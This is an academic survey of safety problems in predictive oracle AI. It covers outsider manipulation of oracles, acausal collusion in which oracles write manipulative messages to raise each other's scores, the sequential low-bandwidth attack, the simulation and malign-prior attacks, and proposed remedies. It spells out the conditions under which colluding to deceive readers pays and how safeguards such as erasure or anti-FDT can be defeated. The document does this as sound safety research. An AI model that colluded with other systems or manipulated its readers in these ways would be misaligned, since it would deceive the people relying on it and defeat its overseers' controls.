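The argument assumes that the oracle picks the message with the highest expected score. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that would do equally well in training by truthfully reporting its estimated probabilities. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, this oracle would not favor the one with the most predictable outcome. They see some reason to expect training to produce truthful oracles, since both kinds must estimate the probabilities, and working out which message would score best is an extra step.

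An outsider can't sway a truthful oracle by offering it a better score. But when two answers would each come true if given, something has to choose between them, and an outsider who knows how the choice is made can influence which answer the oracle gives. Heitzig worries that a capable oracle could learn to exploit any rule that leaves it some discretion, but an outsider can exploit a rule even if it leaves the oracle none.

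The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues propose may choose the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. An outsider who is willing to cause harm after every answer except m* can make m* the safest answer. The scaffold then releases m*, based on a correct prediction that every other answer is more likely to lead to harm. The safety theorem that Bengio and colleagues prove is about dangers that originate in the predictor, so it doesn't cover this one. Their design has an advantage over an oracle that maximises its score, because the people who audit the scaffold's choice can see that it was due to a threat, and can call the police instead of publishing the answer.

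Predicting agents have less influence over the predictor. The predictor treats a released answer as an intervention, so it does not take the release of m* as evidence that someone expected m*. But its existing beliefs about an agent still affect its estimates. If its data suggest that a trader is probably about to hold the price at 130, an honest estimate will be close to 130, and the trader gets what he wants even if the predictor has no interest in its score.

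The remaining protection depends on where those beliefs come from. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor might come to explain its data by positing a hidden strategic actor. They reply that a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that such predictors should be rare among those with a similar training loss. That reply works if the belief in the actor is an error, but if the prior and the data support the belief, the predictor is making no error and more training will only make it more confident. Their argument therefore requires a prior and a dataset that nobody has shaped to produce a particular outcome, and a trader who can't bribe the predictor might still be able to plant evidence in its training data.

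## Oracles that coordinate without communicating

The agent that predicts an oracle's message could itself be an oracle. It has no money to hold a share price at 130, but people act on its answers, and their actions can change another oracle's score. Armstrong later argued that several oracles could use this influence to help one another, and that neither the counterfactual nor the low-bandwidth design would stop them. They would not need to exchange messages, because they could coordinate by predicting each other's choices, which is called acausal cooperation.

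### What each oracle has to offer

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them for its own benefit. But manipulating them for someone else's benefit would not reduce its reward either.

In the earlier example, a bank and a newspaper each run a counterfactual oracle, and each system decides at random, independently of the other, when to erase an answer. When one system erases an answer, people are usually still reading the other oracle's answer. Each oracle can therefore influence the worlds in which the other earns its score, while earning nothing there itself. An oracle's score doesn't depend on whether its published answers are honest, so it can give up that honesty in return for a better score on its erased answers.

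In Armstrong's version, one oracle's manipulative message leads readers to set up a powerful system that helps the other oracle. The system can do this by controlling whatever that oracle was forecasting, so that the forecast comes true, without having to break into the machine that grades the oracle. It could also rerun the oracle's code to find out what the oracle had answered, and help only if the oracle had been manipulative too.

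This argument goes further than Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about asking a second oracle the same question, because it applies even when the two oracles answer unrelated questions. It also needs stronger assumptions. Both oracles must be able to write such a message, readers must act on it, and the resulting system must take effect before the grading.

### The two-oracle game

Each oracle has to choose between an honest and a manipulative message before the random draw, so it can't be honest only when it will be graded. Suppose the bank's system has erased its oracle's answer, and there is a 1% chance that the newspaper's system has erased its oracle's answer too.

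An honest answer from the bank's oracle scores 0.8, unless people read a manipulative message from the newspaper's oracle, in which case it scores 0. A manipulative answer scores 1 if people read a manipulative message from the newspaper's oracle, and 0 otherwise. The bank's oracle then has these expected scores:

| Bank's oracle | Newspaper's oracle honest | Newspaper's oracle manipulative |
|---|---|---|
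| Honest | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.99 |

The 0.008 comes from the 1% of cases in which nobody reads the newspaper's manipulative message. The newspaper faces the same payoffs, so both oracles do better if both are manipulative than if both are honest.

Armstrong gives a general condition for this. If ε is the probability that the other oracle's answer is erased, both oracles gain from joint manipulation when

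gain if people read the other answer > ε/(1 − ε) × loss if nobody reads either answer.

Here the gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the loss is 0.8, and ε/(1 − ε) is about 0.01, so the condition holds because 0.2 is greater than 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.008. Armstrong expects it to hold in most cases because erasures are rare. With these scores, the inequality would reverse only if the developers erased more than one answer in five. The loss could be much smaller than 0.8 if the manipulative part of a message fitted into the last few digits of an otherwise honest number.

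The condition shows that both oracles would benefit from the deal. Whether they would make it depends on how each reasons about the other.

### When two oracles think alike

An evidential oracle treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Suppose the newspaper's oracle makes the same choice as the bank's 95% of the time. For the bank's oracle, manipulation is then worth

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.94,

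and honesty is worth

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.008 ≈ 0.76.

It therefore chooses manipulation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. Oesterheld applies the idea to civilisations in distant parts of the universe, so in principle it does not require contact between a bank and a newspaper. A functional oracle also chooses manipulation if the other oracle runs the same decision procedure, because it then chooses as if it were determining both messages.

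An oracle that uses the counterfactual framing assigns a fixed probability p to the other oracle being manipulative. Manipulation is worth 0.99p to it and honesty is worth 0.8 − 0.792p, so it stays honest unless p is above about 0.45.

This protection is weaker than the prisoner's dilemma might suggest. In that dilemma, a causal agent defects whatever it expects the other player to do. Here, an oracle's best reply is to match the honesty or manipulation it expects from the others, so causal reasoning protects the readers only while the oracles expect honesty from each other.

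Two oracles can match even if different organisations built them, though 95% sounds high. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post about functional decision theory (FDT), discusses how to tell whether two processes make the same choices. The simplest case is identical code on two machines, which could easily happen if the bank and the newspaper bought their oracles from the same company. But processes can also match in one respect and differ in every other, as in the post's example of thermostats from rival firms that share no circuitry but both turn on the heating when a room gets too cold.

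The oracles likewise need to match only in whether they would manipulate their readers. If the newspaper's oracle is honest in 95% of the cases where the bank's is, the evidential calculation favours manipulation as long as the newspaper's oracle manipulates in at least about 77% of the cases where the bank's does.

The oracles might still fail to agree on a scheme. Suppose two schemes are equally good, each works only if both oracles pick it, and neither oracle can tell which the other prefers. They will then match half the time at best, so manipulation is worth at most 0.495, which is less than honesty is worth. Copies of the same program wouldn't have this difficulty.

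### One oracle at different times

The partner can also be the same oracle answering another question. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that cares only about its score on the current question might still cooperate with itself across questions. Accepting a slightly worse score now is evidence that it does the same on other questions, and those answers may improve its score on this one. Later answers can also help if they arrive before the current question is graded.

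Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions. On each, it can give a slightly worse answer that lowers its score on that question by 0.05 but raises its score on each of the other 99 by 0.001. If it does so every time, its score on each question rises by a net 0.049, because it loses 0.05 and gains 0.099. An oracle that uses evidential or functional decision theory would therefore give the worse answers, even though it cares about only one question at a time.

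This game is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the one between the bank and the newspaper. An oracle that uses the counterfactual framing refuses to give the worse answer, regardless of what it expects its other answers to be, because it always loses 0.05 by giving it. Treating each question as a separate episode, as both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs do, is therefore much safer with causal reasoning than without it.

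### A partner with a known commitment

Armstrong doesn't think building a causal oracle is enough, mainly because developers can control only their own oracles. If they controlled every oracle, they could use simpler remedies, such as a shared random draw.

Suppose the bank's oracle is causal, the newspaper's is functional, and each knows the other's code. The newspaper's oracle commits itself to manipulation. The bank's oracle can work this out from the code, so its p rises to nearly 1. It compares 0.99 for manipulation with 0.008 for honesty and chooses manipulation. This is consistent with causal reasoning, because the bank's oracle is responding to a fact about the other oracle.

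The newspaper's oracle also gains from this, since it scores 0.99 instead of 0.8. It doesn't have to act first or announce anything, as long as the bank's oracle can foresee its choice. So it has a reason to make its reasoning easy to predict.

The bank's oracle can't protect its readers by committing to honesty in return. A causal oracle picks whatever has the highest expected score when the time comes to choose, and honesty would lower its expected score by 0.982. Making the bank's oracle functional would not help either, because two functional oracles would both be willing to make the deal.

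### Choosing as if there were no deal

Armstrong's remedy uses functional reasoning to predict the other oracles and causal reasoning to choose the answer. He calls it anti-FDT. It has three steps:

1. The developers pick a default output, and the oracle assumes that its own decision procedure will produce it.
2. The oracle works out how everyone else would reply to that default. It assumes that any copy or simulation of itself also produces the default, and that anyone who predicts it correctly predicts the default.
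3. It holds those replies fixed and chooses the message with the highest expected score.

If a₀ is the default and r(a₀) stands for the others' replies to it, the value of a message m is

Σ P(w | r(a₀), do(m)) × S(w, m).

Suppose the bank's oracle answers honestly by default. The newspaper's oracle would then score 0 for manipulation and 0.8 for honesty, so it answers honestly. Given that answer, the bank's oracle would also score 0.8 for honesty and 0 for manipulation, so it is honest too. The newspaper's oracle can predict this, so it has no reason to manipulate.

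The anti-FDT oracle responds to what the newspaper's oracle would do if there were no prospect of a deal, whereas an ordinary causal oracle would have responded to what its partner was actually going to do.

The remedy depends on the default. If the default were manipulative, the newspaper's oracle would reply with manipulation, and the bank's oracle would then do the same. Armstrong describes a variant with no set default, which starts from whatever functional decision theory recommends and then looks for a better reply. He says this variant doesn't solve the problem of colluding oracles. In the two-oracle game, functional decision theory recommends manipulation to two matching oracles, and neither can then do better by switching to honesty.

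Rubi and Johannes make a similar suggestion: the oracle predicts what would happen if a simple oracle with a fixed set of probabilities replaced it. Removing the oracle without replacing it works less well, because people in the imagined world would still want an answer and might build another oracle, which would have to imagine a world without itself, and so on.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* combines causal and functional reasoning in the opposite order. Its agent starts with the causally best act, looks for processes elsewhere that match its own, and switches to a different act if it can profit from the match. In the two-oracle game, this agent would start out honest and switch to manipulation if it were more than about 81% confident of a match. The agent returns to causal reasoning when someone tries to extort it, but that exception doesn't apply here because the other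 oracle is offering a trade. The design suits an agent that should benefit from cooperation, so it is a poor fit for an oracle whose cooperation harms its readers.

### How the remedy can fail

The newspaper's oracle could pretend that it would manipulate its readers whatever the bank's oracle did. If the bank's oracle believes this, it concludes in the second step that the newspaper's oracle would manipulate even in response to an honest default, and in the third step it chooses manipulation. To avoid this, the bank's oracle has to recognize that the commitment is a bluff, since the newspaper's oracle would gain nothing from manipulating readers if the bank's oracle were honest.

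Sometimes the commitment is real because an earlier agent built the newspaper's oracle to produce only manipulative messages. The bank's oracle then has to work out what that agent would have built if it had expected honesty. This requires knowing who built the newspaper's oracle and why, and a hostile builder would try to hide both. However, anti-FDT avoids one difficult judgement. A functional agent has to distinguish fair trades, which it wants to accept, from extortion, which it wants to refuse. An anti-FDT oracle should ignore both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

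The method also gives the oracle false beliefs about its partners, since they respond to its real answer and not to the default. In the earlier example, the toy company would earn 6 without a forecast. If the default for the bank's oracle is to say nothing, it assumes that the newspaper's oracle will forecast 6, and so it forecasts 7.8. But if the newspaper's oracle follows this reasoning, it forecasts 8.88. After an erasure at the bank, the company earns about 9.53, so the bank's forecast is too low by about 1.73.

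An opponent can exploit such errors. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If an anti-FDT player who wants a match has heads as its default, it expects its opponent to choose tails, so it chooses tails too. An opponent who knows the rule chooses heads and wins every time. Armstrong regards this kind of loss as a drawback that comes with rejecting every deal.

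Anti-FDT is also unstable. An agent that follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy, so it can often expect a higher score from a successor that reasons differently. If it could redesign itself, it would drop the rule, and training that rewards high scores might remove the rule too.

Developers might not notice the change. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoning by default, because an oracle's predictions do not affect the outcomes in its training data. But they add that a capable acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one on those examples, and behave differently only when that was to its advantage.

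### Short answers in sequence

Low-bandwidth oracles are scored when people read their answers. If several of them choose their answers at the same time and in isolation, causal reasoning protects readers about as well as it does with counterfactual oracles. This protection fails if each oracle sees the earlier answers before choosing its own.

Suppose one low-bandwidth oracle gives its answer on Monday, and another, which can see Monday's answer, gives its own on Tuesday. The developers grade both on Friday. Honest answers score 0.8 each. Each answer on the permitted lists is harmless by itself, but one combination, z₁ on Monday followed by z₂ on Tuesday, leads to an outcome that gives both oracles a score of 1.

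If Tuesday's oracle sees z₁, it gives z₂, because completing the combination scores 1 and an honest answer scores at most 0.8. Monday's oracle foresees this and gives z₁. Monday's answer causes Tuesday's, so no acausal reasoning is involved. The same argument works for a chain of any length, as long as the outcome arrives in time to reward every oracle in it. Armstrong concludes that more exotic decision theories won't help.

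Grading Monday's oracle before running Tuesday's would prevent this, and Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend doing so. But if each answer takes a week to grade, ten short answers take ten weeks.

Counterfactual oracles avoid this problem. The combination works only if people read both answers, and then neither oracle gets any reward. If the system erases Monday's answer, Tuesday's oracle can't respond to it.

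### Which combinations are safe

Armstrong's verdicts depend on the design, the decision theory and the order in which the oracles answer.

| Oracles | Decision theory | Order of answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | All causal | Any | Safe |
| Counterfactual | Some anti-FDT, the rest causal | Any | Safe |
| Counterfactual | All but one anti-FDT | Any | Safe |
| Low-bandwidth | Any of the three mixtures above | Simultaneous and isolated | Safe |
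| Low-bandwidth | Any | In sequence | Dangerous |
| Either design | All functional, or functional and causal | Any | Dangerous |

A single functional oracle among many anti-FDT oracles is harmless because it has no other oracle to make a deal with, but two functional oracles could make a deal with each other. The verdict on causal counterfactual oracles seems too generous, because if two of them each expected the other to manipulate, both would choose to manipulate.

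Armstrong also considers oracles safe if their episodes don't overlap, so that none can affect another's score. Developers could get a similar benefit from a single counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke let it answer many questions under one erasure and add up the scores. After an erasure, nobody reads any of its answers, so it can't use some to help the others.

However, a single oracle may not know it is the only one. If it suspects that others exist, it could write a message that would help any oracle willing to do the same. With the scores used here and a 95% match, an evidential oracle would need to be about 82% confident that a partner existed to do this. For a hard question where an honest answer scores only 0.1, about 11% confidence would be enough.

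All these conclusions also assume that each oracle knows which one it is. If it doesn't, even a causal oracle may choose its answer as if it were setting a policy for every oracle it might be.

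## An oracle that may be inside a simulation

An outsider who wants to forecast an oracle's message can run a copy of the oracle on the same question. If the copy is exact and receives the same input, neither the copy nor the original can tell which one it is. Beliefs about self-location are beliefs about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in.

The counterfactual framing protected an honest oracle because its message came after the outsider's forecast and couldn't affect it. But a copy's message does affect the forecast, so an oracle that may be the copy has to count the outsider's reaction among the possible effects of its message.

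This can change causal decision theory's usual recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the chooser before filling the opaque box, and both the copy and the original want the original to end up with as much money as possible. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the chooser is the copy, while taking both boxes gains $1,000 if the chooser is the original. If the probability of being the copy is s, causal decision theory recommends taking one box when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which happens once s is above about 0.1%.

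### How likely the copy is, and how much it can score

Suppose the outsider wants the message m* and grades the copy himself. Inside his simulation, m* scores R and an honest answer scores 0. Nobody interferes in the real world, where an honest answer scores h and m* scores 0. For a causal oracle, m* is worth sR and honesty is worth (1 − s)h, so it gives m* when

s > h / (R + h).

The table shows this threshold for a hard question, with h = 0.2, and an easy one, with h = 0.8.

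| Which real answers earn a score | Score for m* in the simulation | Threshold for s, hard question | Threshold for s, easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Only erased answers | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

In the bottom row, the real system erases one answer in a hundred, while the outsider treats every simulated answer as erased. An honest answer then earns the original only 0.01h on average, but m* still earns the copy the full score. Erasure stopped the trader who had to read the forecast, but here it makes the oracle much easier to manipulate.

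A ceiling on the score rules out the 1,000 but doesn't limit the number of copies. If the oracle thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of N copies, s is N/(N + 1). A single copy therefore makes s 1/2, which passes every threshold in the table. The outsider also saves money, because he only has to hold a simulated share price at 130.

All this assumes that the oracle values a score received inside a simulation. If it cared only about the score from the real grader, the outsider would have to make m* come true in reality after the copy gave it. A causal oracle that expected the original to be honest would then have no reason to give m*. If it were the copy, giving m* would lead the outsider to make m* come true, and the original's honest answer would score 0. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium again, but so is giving m*, as with an agent that only forecasts the message.

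An oracle that asks which policy would be best for itself and its copy together reaches a different conclusion, because the original scores 1 if both give m* and only h if both are honest. Armstrong warns that this kind of reasoning would also undo his anti-FDT remedy.

The oracle also needs a reason to think that a copy exists. If a rival company has obtained its code, ordinary evidence could give it that reason. A distant civilisation can't leave hints in the copy's input, because the input would then differ from the original's. The oracle would have to work out from theory alone that the civilisation exists and which message it wants.

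### A predictor that chooses nothing

Simulations can also mislead an oracle that just reports its probabilities without trying to improve its score. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines that humanity has built an honest, superintelligent oracle and must decide whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. People ask the oracle how humanity's President will look back on the decision in ten years.

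Suppose the real chance that the President will approve of having gone to war is 70%. The aliens, however, have run many simulations of this moment in which war always ends in regret. If the oracle gives a probability w to being in one of them, it reports

(1 − w) × 0.7 + w × 0.

With w = 0.9, that is 7%, and people who trust the figure will probably surrender.

The counterfactual framing can't help here, because w is a belief the oracle held before it considered any message. Even if w is correct because 90% of the oracles in its position really are simulated, the people who asked live in the real world and needed to hear 70%.

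### The universal prior

In this example, w came from counting simulations. Christiano argued that w could be high for an idealised predictor even if nobody had told it about any simulators. His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior.

To define it exactly, fix a programming language in which no program forms the beginning of another. The prior gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. The weight of a sequence x, written M(x), is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x. After observing x, the predictor gives the next bit a probability of

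M(x1) / M(x)

of being 1, where x1 means x followed by a 1. Programs that don't reproduce the observations so far drop out, and each bit saved doubles a program's weight. If two programs both fit the data and one is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times as much influence on the prediction.

The predictor does not penalize programs for running slowly, so the shortest program that fits may be very roundabout. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, another the universe from its beginning, and another a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The whole universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth because its starting conditions are simpler, but the program must also specify where in the universe the typing occurs.

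Christiano retold his argument as a story in the discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very long-lived civilisation discovers that its physics can be described by a tiny program. It realises that anyone who uses the universal prior will give its world some weight, and it simulates other civilisations to learn who uses the prior and for which decisions. It then guesses which features of its own world a program might read as output, such as the events with the highest energy, and uses them to write a message. The message begins with the observations that a user of the prior will have made before an important decision, and continues with whatever the civilisation wants that user to expect next.

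Most of these guesses will be wrong, but the civilisation can try many of them at once. Programs that read the wrong feature produce output that doesn't match the user's data, which eliminates them. Any that read the right one fit the data perfectly until the important moment.

Christiano's argument depends on the length of the program needed for the ordinary explanation. To predict the data from a camera on Earth, a program must contain the laws of physics and a rule for finding that camera and decoding its hard drive. He thinks this rule is long, because nothing in the underlying program makes the camera stand out. A civilisation, however, can write its message in a place that a short rule can specify.

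Such a civilisation also saves bits by copying only sequences that matter to it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that it would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions within them. Ignoring the rest would multiply its weight on the decisions it cares about by a billion to a trillion, which saves about 30 to 40 bits.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a decision. People use a predictor to learn today what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A civilisation that controlled this prediction could show its own text to readers who believed it came from a year of careful thought.

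### Counting the bits

The author of the post to which Christiano was replying doubted that the civilisation's route was the cheap one. A short program could search directly for sequences that matter to decision-makers and continue them honestly. The author guessed that this would take about 30 bits. The route through a civilisation came to 96:

- 18 bits for the civilisation to emerge
- 18 for the program not to have begun its output before then
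- 40 for the civilisation to guess correctly which features it can use
- 15 for it to decide to copy important sequences
- 5 for it to decide to deceive.

On these figures, the honest program outweighs the deceptive one by a factor of 2^66. The author later reduced the 40 to 25, which still leaves a factor of 2^51, or about two quadrillion.

Christiano replied that for any rule that picks out important predictions, there is a simpler rule that picks out some pattern a civilisation can produce on purpose. If he is right, the deceptive program has the advantage. He called the last two estimates "not totally indefensible" but found them surprisingly low, since they imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try this. His own main doubt was whether any civilisation would be motivated to do it.

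Nobody can measure these lengths, and an error of a few dozen bits is enough to change which one is shortest. The exchange gives reason to think capture of the universal prior is possible, but no way to estimate how likely it is.

### Why the predictor asks where it is

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks the danger goes well beyond this one prior. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she tells a story about a being that wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it, and soon understands their world well enough to do so.

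But it can't explain why it is the summoned being instead of a wizard or a milkmaid. It works out which simple universes produce intelligent life and finds that many civilisations in them would want to simulate a world like this one from the point of view of the being everyone relies on. That would explain its position, so it decides that the simulators are its true summoners and serves them.

According to Kosoy, such an attack requires an AI that favours simple explanations, can reason about which civilisations exist, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. She calls an AI that meets the last condition Cartesian. A Cartesian AI needs a "bridge rule" that connects each theory of the world to what its sensors record. For an ordinary theory, the rule has to pick out one machine in a vast universe. Simulators who care only about that machine can make its inputs easy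 to find, so the hypothesis that the AI is in their simulation needs a shorter rule.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* reaches a similar diagnosis. The universal prior assigns low probability to its user running on a computer, so a user that finds itself inside a robot has a surprising fact to explain. An oracle's builders don't find its location surprising, and an oracle that shared their knowledge would have less need to explain its location by positing simulators.

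A commenter on Kosoy's review doubted that a more humanlike AI would act on such remote reasoning, and suggested that it could stop and ask people whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated some conflict, she thought it would still act on the simulation hypothesis, because a Cartesian AI would find that hypothesis astronomically more probable.

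She expects a robust defence to require hypotheses that don't start from the AI's own viewpoint, and has worked on a theory of this kind called infra-Bayesian physicalism. The "infra-Bayesian" part lets a predictor hold a set of probability distributions where it can't justify a single one. This matters because no real oracle can hold an exact description of a universe that contains it. Episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) gives the example of a sequence whose odd-numbered bits are hard to model. An ordinary predictor might treat those bits as fair coin tosses and be wrong if two thirds are zeros, whereas a suitable set would include both possibilities.

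### Costs, rivals and better predictions

Simulating other worlds takes computing power that a civilisation could use for things it values more. But *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the amount needed is largely fixed while the number of worlds to influence is huge, and that some universes may have computing power to spare.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a harder problem. The simulators could influence the universal prior, which nobody can use, but not the faster predictors used in practice. People who build a predictor for practical use want quick answers, so they will favour fast programs, and a program that contains a whole universe, most of it irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow. To see how a user's predictor treats their own world, the simulators would also have to simulate a world that simulates theirs, and this inner copy would always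 lag behind them.

A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust and what the other nine will get wrong without simulating the government. But guessing well doesn't make the simulators' program faster, and speed seems the best reason to doubt that the simulation argument applies to real oracles as it stands. Hubinger has argued that a preference for speed is not a complete defence, because a fast program can search for another program and run that.

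Competition between simulators may not help much. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a hundred rival civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with one another. Even if their influences cancelled exactly, the forecast would still be wrong. In the war example, suppose half the simulators want the oracle to report 0% and half want 100%. With w still at 0.9, it reports 0.07 + 0.45, or 52%, instead of the correct 70%.

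A program can forecast correctly a million times and then give a false forecast without having that change written into it. It only has to describe a simple world where a civilisation evolves and decides to predict well until the right moment to lie. Such a program may therefore be simpler than it looks, although ordinary hypotheses may still predict better.

A theorem limits the damage. If an honest program k bits long predicts the data, the universal prior's total extra error, measured by the logarithmic score, is at most about k bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, so if the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the prior can make roughly a hundred such errors. A hundred errors hardly matter over a million weather forecasts, but a simulator could save them for decisions about war.

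Each failed prediction of interference should also count against the simulation hypothesis. *Changing my mind* argues that such a hypothesis must specify when the interference comes, and that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. A predictor should therefore eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. In Wei Dai's version of the argument, simulators can slow that learning by ending each simulation soon after they interfere. They can then reuse the computer for a new simulation that starts from the real world's latest, undisturbed state.

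### Two oracles that simulate each other

An oracle's own simulation can also mislead it, even when nobody is simulating the oracle's users. A forum commenter described two oracles, one forecasting share prices and the other crop yields. Each simulates a world without itself, but with the other oracle still in it, and reports what happens there. Neither tries to maximise a score or cooperate with the other.

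Suppose the share-price forecast encodes a hostile AI program, and someone in the crop oracle's simulation runs it. The program takes control of farming and makes the crop yields encode the same program, and the crop oracle accurately reports those yields. In the share-price oracle's simulation, the crop forecast releases the program, which manipulates the stock market so that share prices encode it. Each harmful forecast therefore makes the other correct.

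A pair of harmless forecasts could be just as consistent. The example gives no reason to expect the harmful pair, but it shows that causal reasoning and indifference to the score aren't enough to rule it out. The commenter's remedy resembles Armstrong's default output. Each oracle supposes that its own program returns nothing wherever anyone runs it, so the other oracle has no partner and the loop disappears.

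To do this, an oracle has to recognise every process in its simulated world that computes its answer, however indirectly. It also has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't, which is a difficulty for functional decision theory too.

### Fixing the oracle's position

Armstrong's answer to uncertainty about position is for the developers to tell the oracle in advance that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question. They also tell it to behave as though this were true even if it isn't. For an oracle that chooses its message, this is equivalent to setting s to zero in the earlier formula. Honesty is then worth h and m* is worth nothing, however many copies the outsider runs.

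A commenter on his post asked what makes this box special if the oracle is an ordinary trained model, since a distant superintelligence could have generated the model's current input and all its training data. Armstrong suggested describing both kinds of world to the oracle and telling it to give the simulated kind a prior probability of zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so this would remove w as well as s. He conceded that this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but expected it to work against most others.

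The commenter replied that this assumes the developers can choose the oracle's prior before they build it. If they instead train a general question-answering model and add the instruction to its questions, a simulator can add the same instruction to the simulated questions. The simulator can also design the simulation so that the model's training error is lowest when it gives the answer the simulator wants, whatever the instruction says.

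This objection seems stronger for a predictor than for an oracle that chooses. An oracle that chooses could follow a rule to act as if it were real, even while it suspected otherwise. A predictor that reports its beliefs has to exclude the simulation hypotheses, and programs aren't labelled as simulations. Banning every program that contains a simulated world would also exclude good hypotheses. For example, an accurate model of a weather forecasting office has to include the simulations that the forecasters run.

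*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests making the prior hard to predict instead. The developers could use very precise historical data to choose the programming language in which program length is measured. Simulators would have to reproduce that history exactly to know which language to target, and without that knowledge they couldn't concentrate their efforts on one user. But this too requires developers who can choose a prior, and those who train a model determine its prior only indirectly, through its data and training method.

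## How trained predictors come to treat their own answers

Developers choose a trained predictor's data and loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), but they don't specify either framing directly. The data and loss only partly determine how the predictor treats its own answers. It can end up with the evidential framing without anyone intending this, for instance by learning from people who had information it lacks.

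### Copying an expert who knew more

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of which box she opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what she was told.

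When the model only watches the expert, it predicts well. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

Now the model takes her place without the tip. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in this case box 1. In all its records, box 1 contained the prize whenever someone opened it. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the true probability is 1/2. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

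In the records, the location of the prize influenced both the choice of box and what was inside, so it is a confounder, like the quality of the data in the case of confident wording. The location doesn't influence a random pick, so P(prize | box 1) = 1 is correct for the expert but wrong for the model. An oracle that used that probability to evaluate its own choices would be using the evidential framing.

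The same mistake can occur in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when he asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. The chatbot still treats its first answer as evidence about the menu, as if someone who had seen the menu had written it.

### Dropping the likelihood of one's own act

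Let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it then observes. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The correct version for the model's own actions is the lower one. It drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true. The model can still learn from what its action brings about, but the action itself tells it nothing.

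Ortega and colleagues also use a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by giving each lever an equal chance of being the best, then pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Under the lower formula, the probability that lever 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the upper formula, it rises to 33%, because that formula also counts the pull as evidence. A loss is three times as likely if lever 3 isn't the best, but the expert is six times as likely to pull it if it is. Ten losses in a row on lever 3 would raise the probability under the upper formula to more than 99%.

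They ran the model three times with each formula, for twenty rounds per run, and lever 1 was the best choice. In one run with the upper formula, the model pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won only five times. In another it mostly pulled lever 2, and in the third it found lever 1. With the lower formula, it settled on lever 1 in all three runs. Six short runs are too few to show how often the error occurs, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

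Using the correction requires knowing what causes what. If someone watched which box the player picked and then slipped the prize into it, the records would look the same, since every opened box would contain the prize, but the model's certainty would now be justified. More records of this kind can't show which game produced them. Similarly, if forecasts of 130 have always come before prices of 130, the trader may have reacted to the forecasts or predicted them. The counterfactual framing counts the correlation only if he reacted to the forecasts.

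The mistake does little harm when the model has the information the expert had. If the context already reveals where the prize is, the pick adds no information, and both formulas give the same answer. An oracle is therefore most at risk on questions where it has little information. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model is later trained on its own text, that training will reinforce its mistakes.

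### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a network to treat its actions as interventions. They use factual teaching for observations. The network predicts the next observation and incurs a loss if it gave the actual outcome a low probability.

Counterfactual teaching is used to train the network's own actions. The network gives each possible action a probability, draws one at random and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done in the same position. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to her action, and there is no penalty for the action it took. Despite the similar name, this method is unrelated to erasing answers.

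The method works because a random draw carries no information about the prize. Over thousands of training games, the prize is in box 1 half the times the network opens it, so the network's loss is lowest when it predicts 1/2. It learns not to treat its own pick as evidence, without being given a causal diagram.

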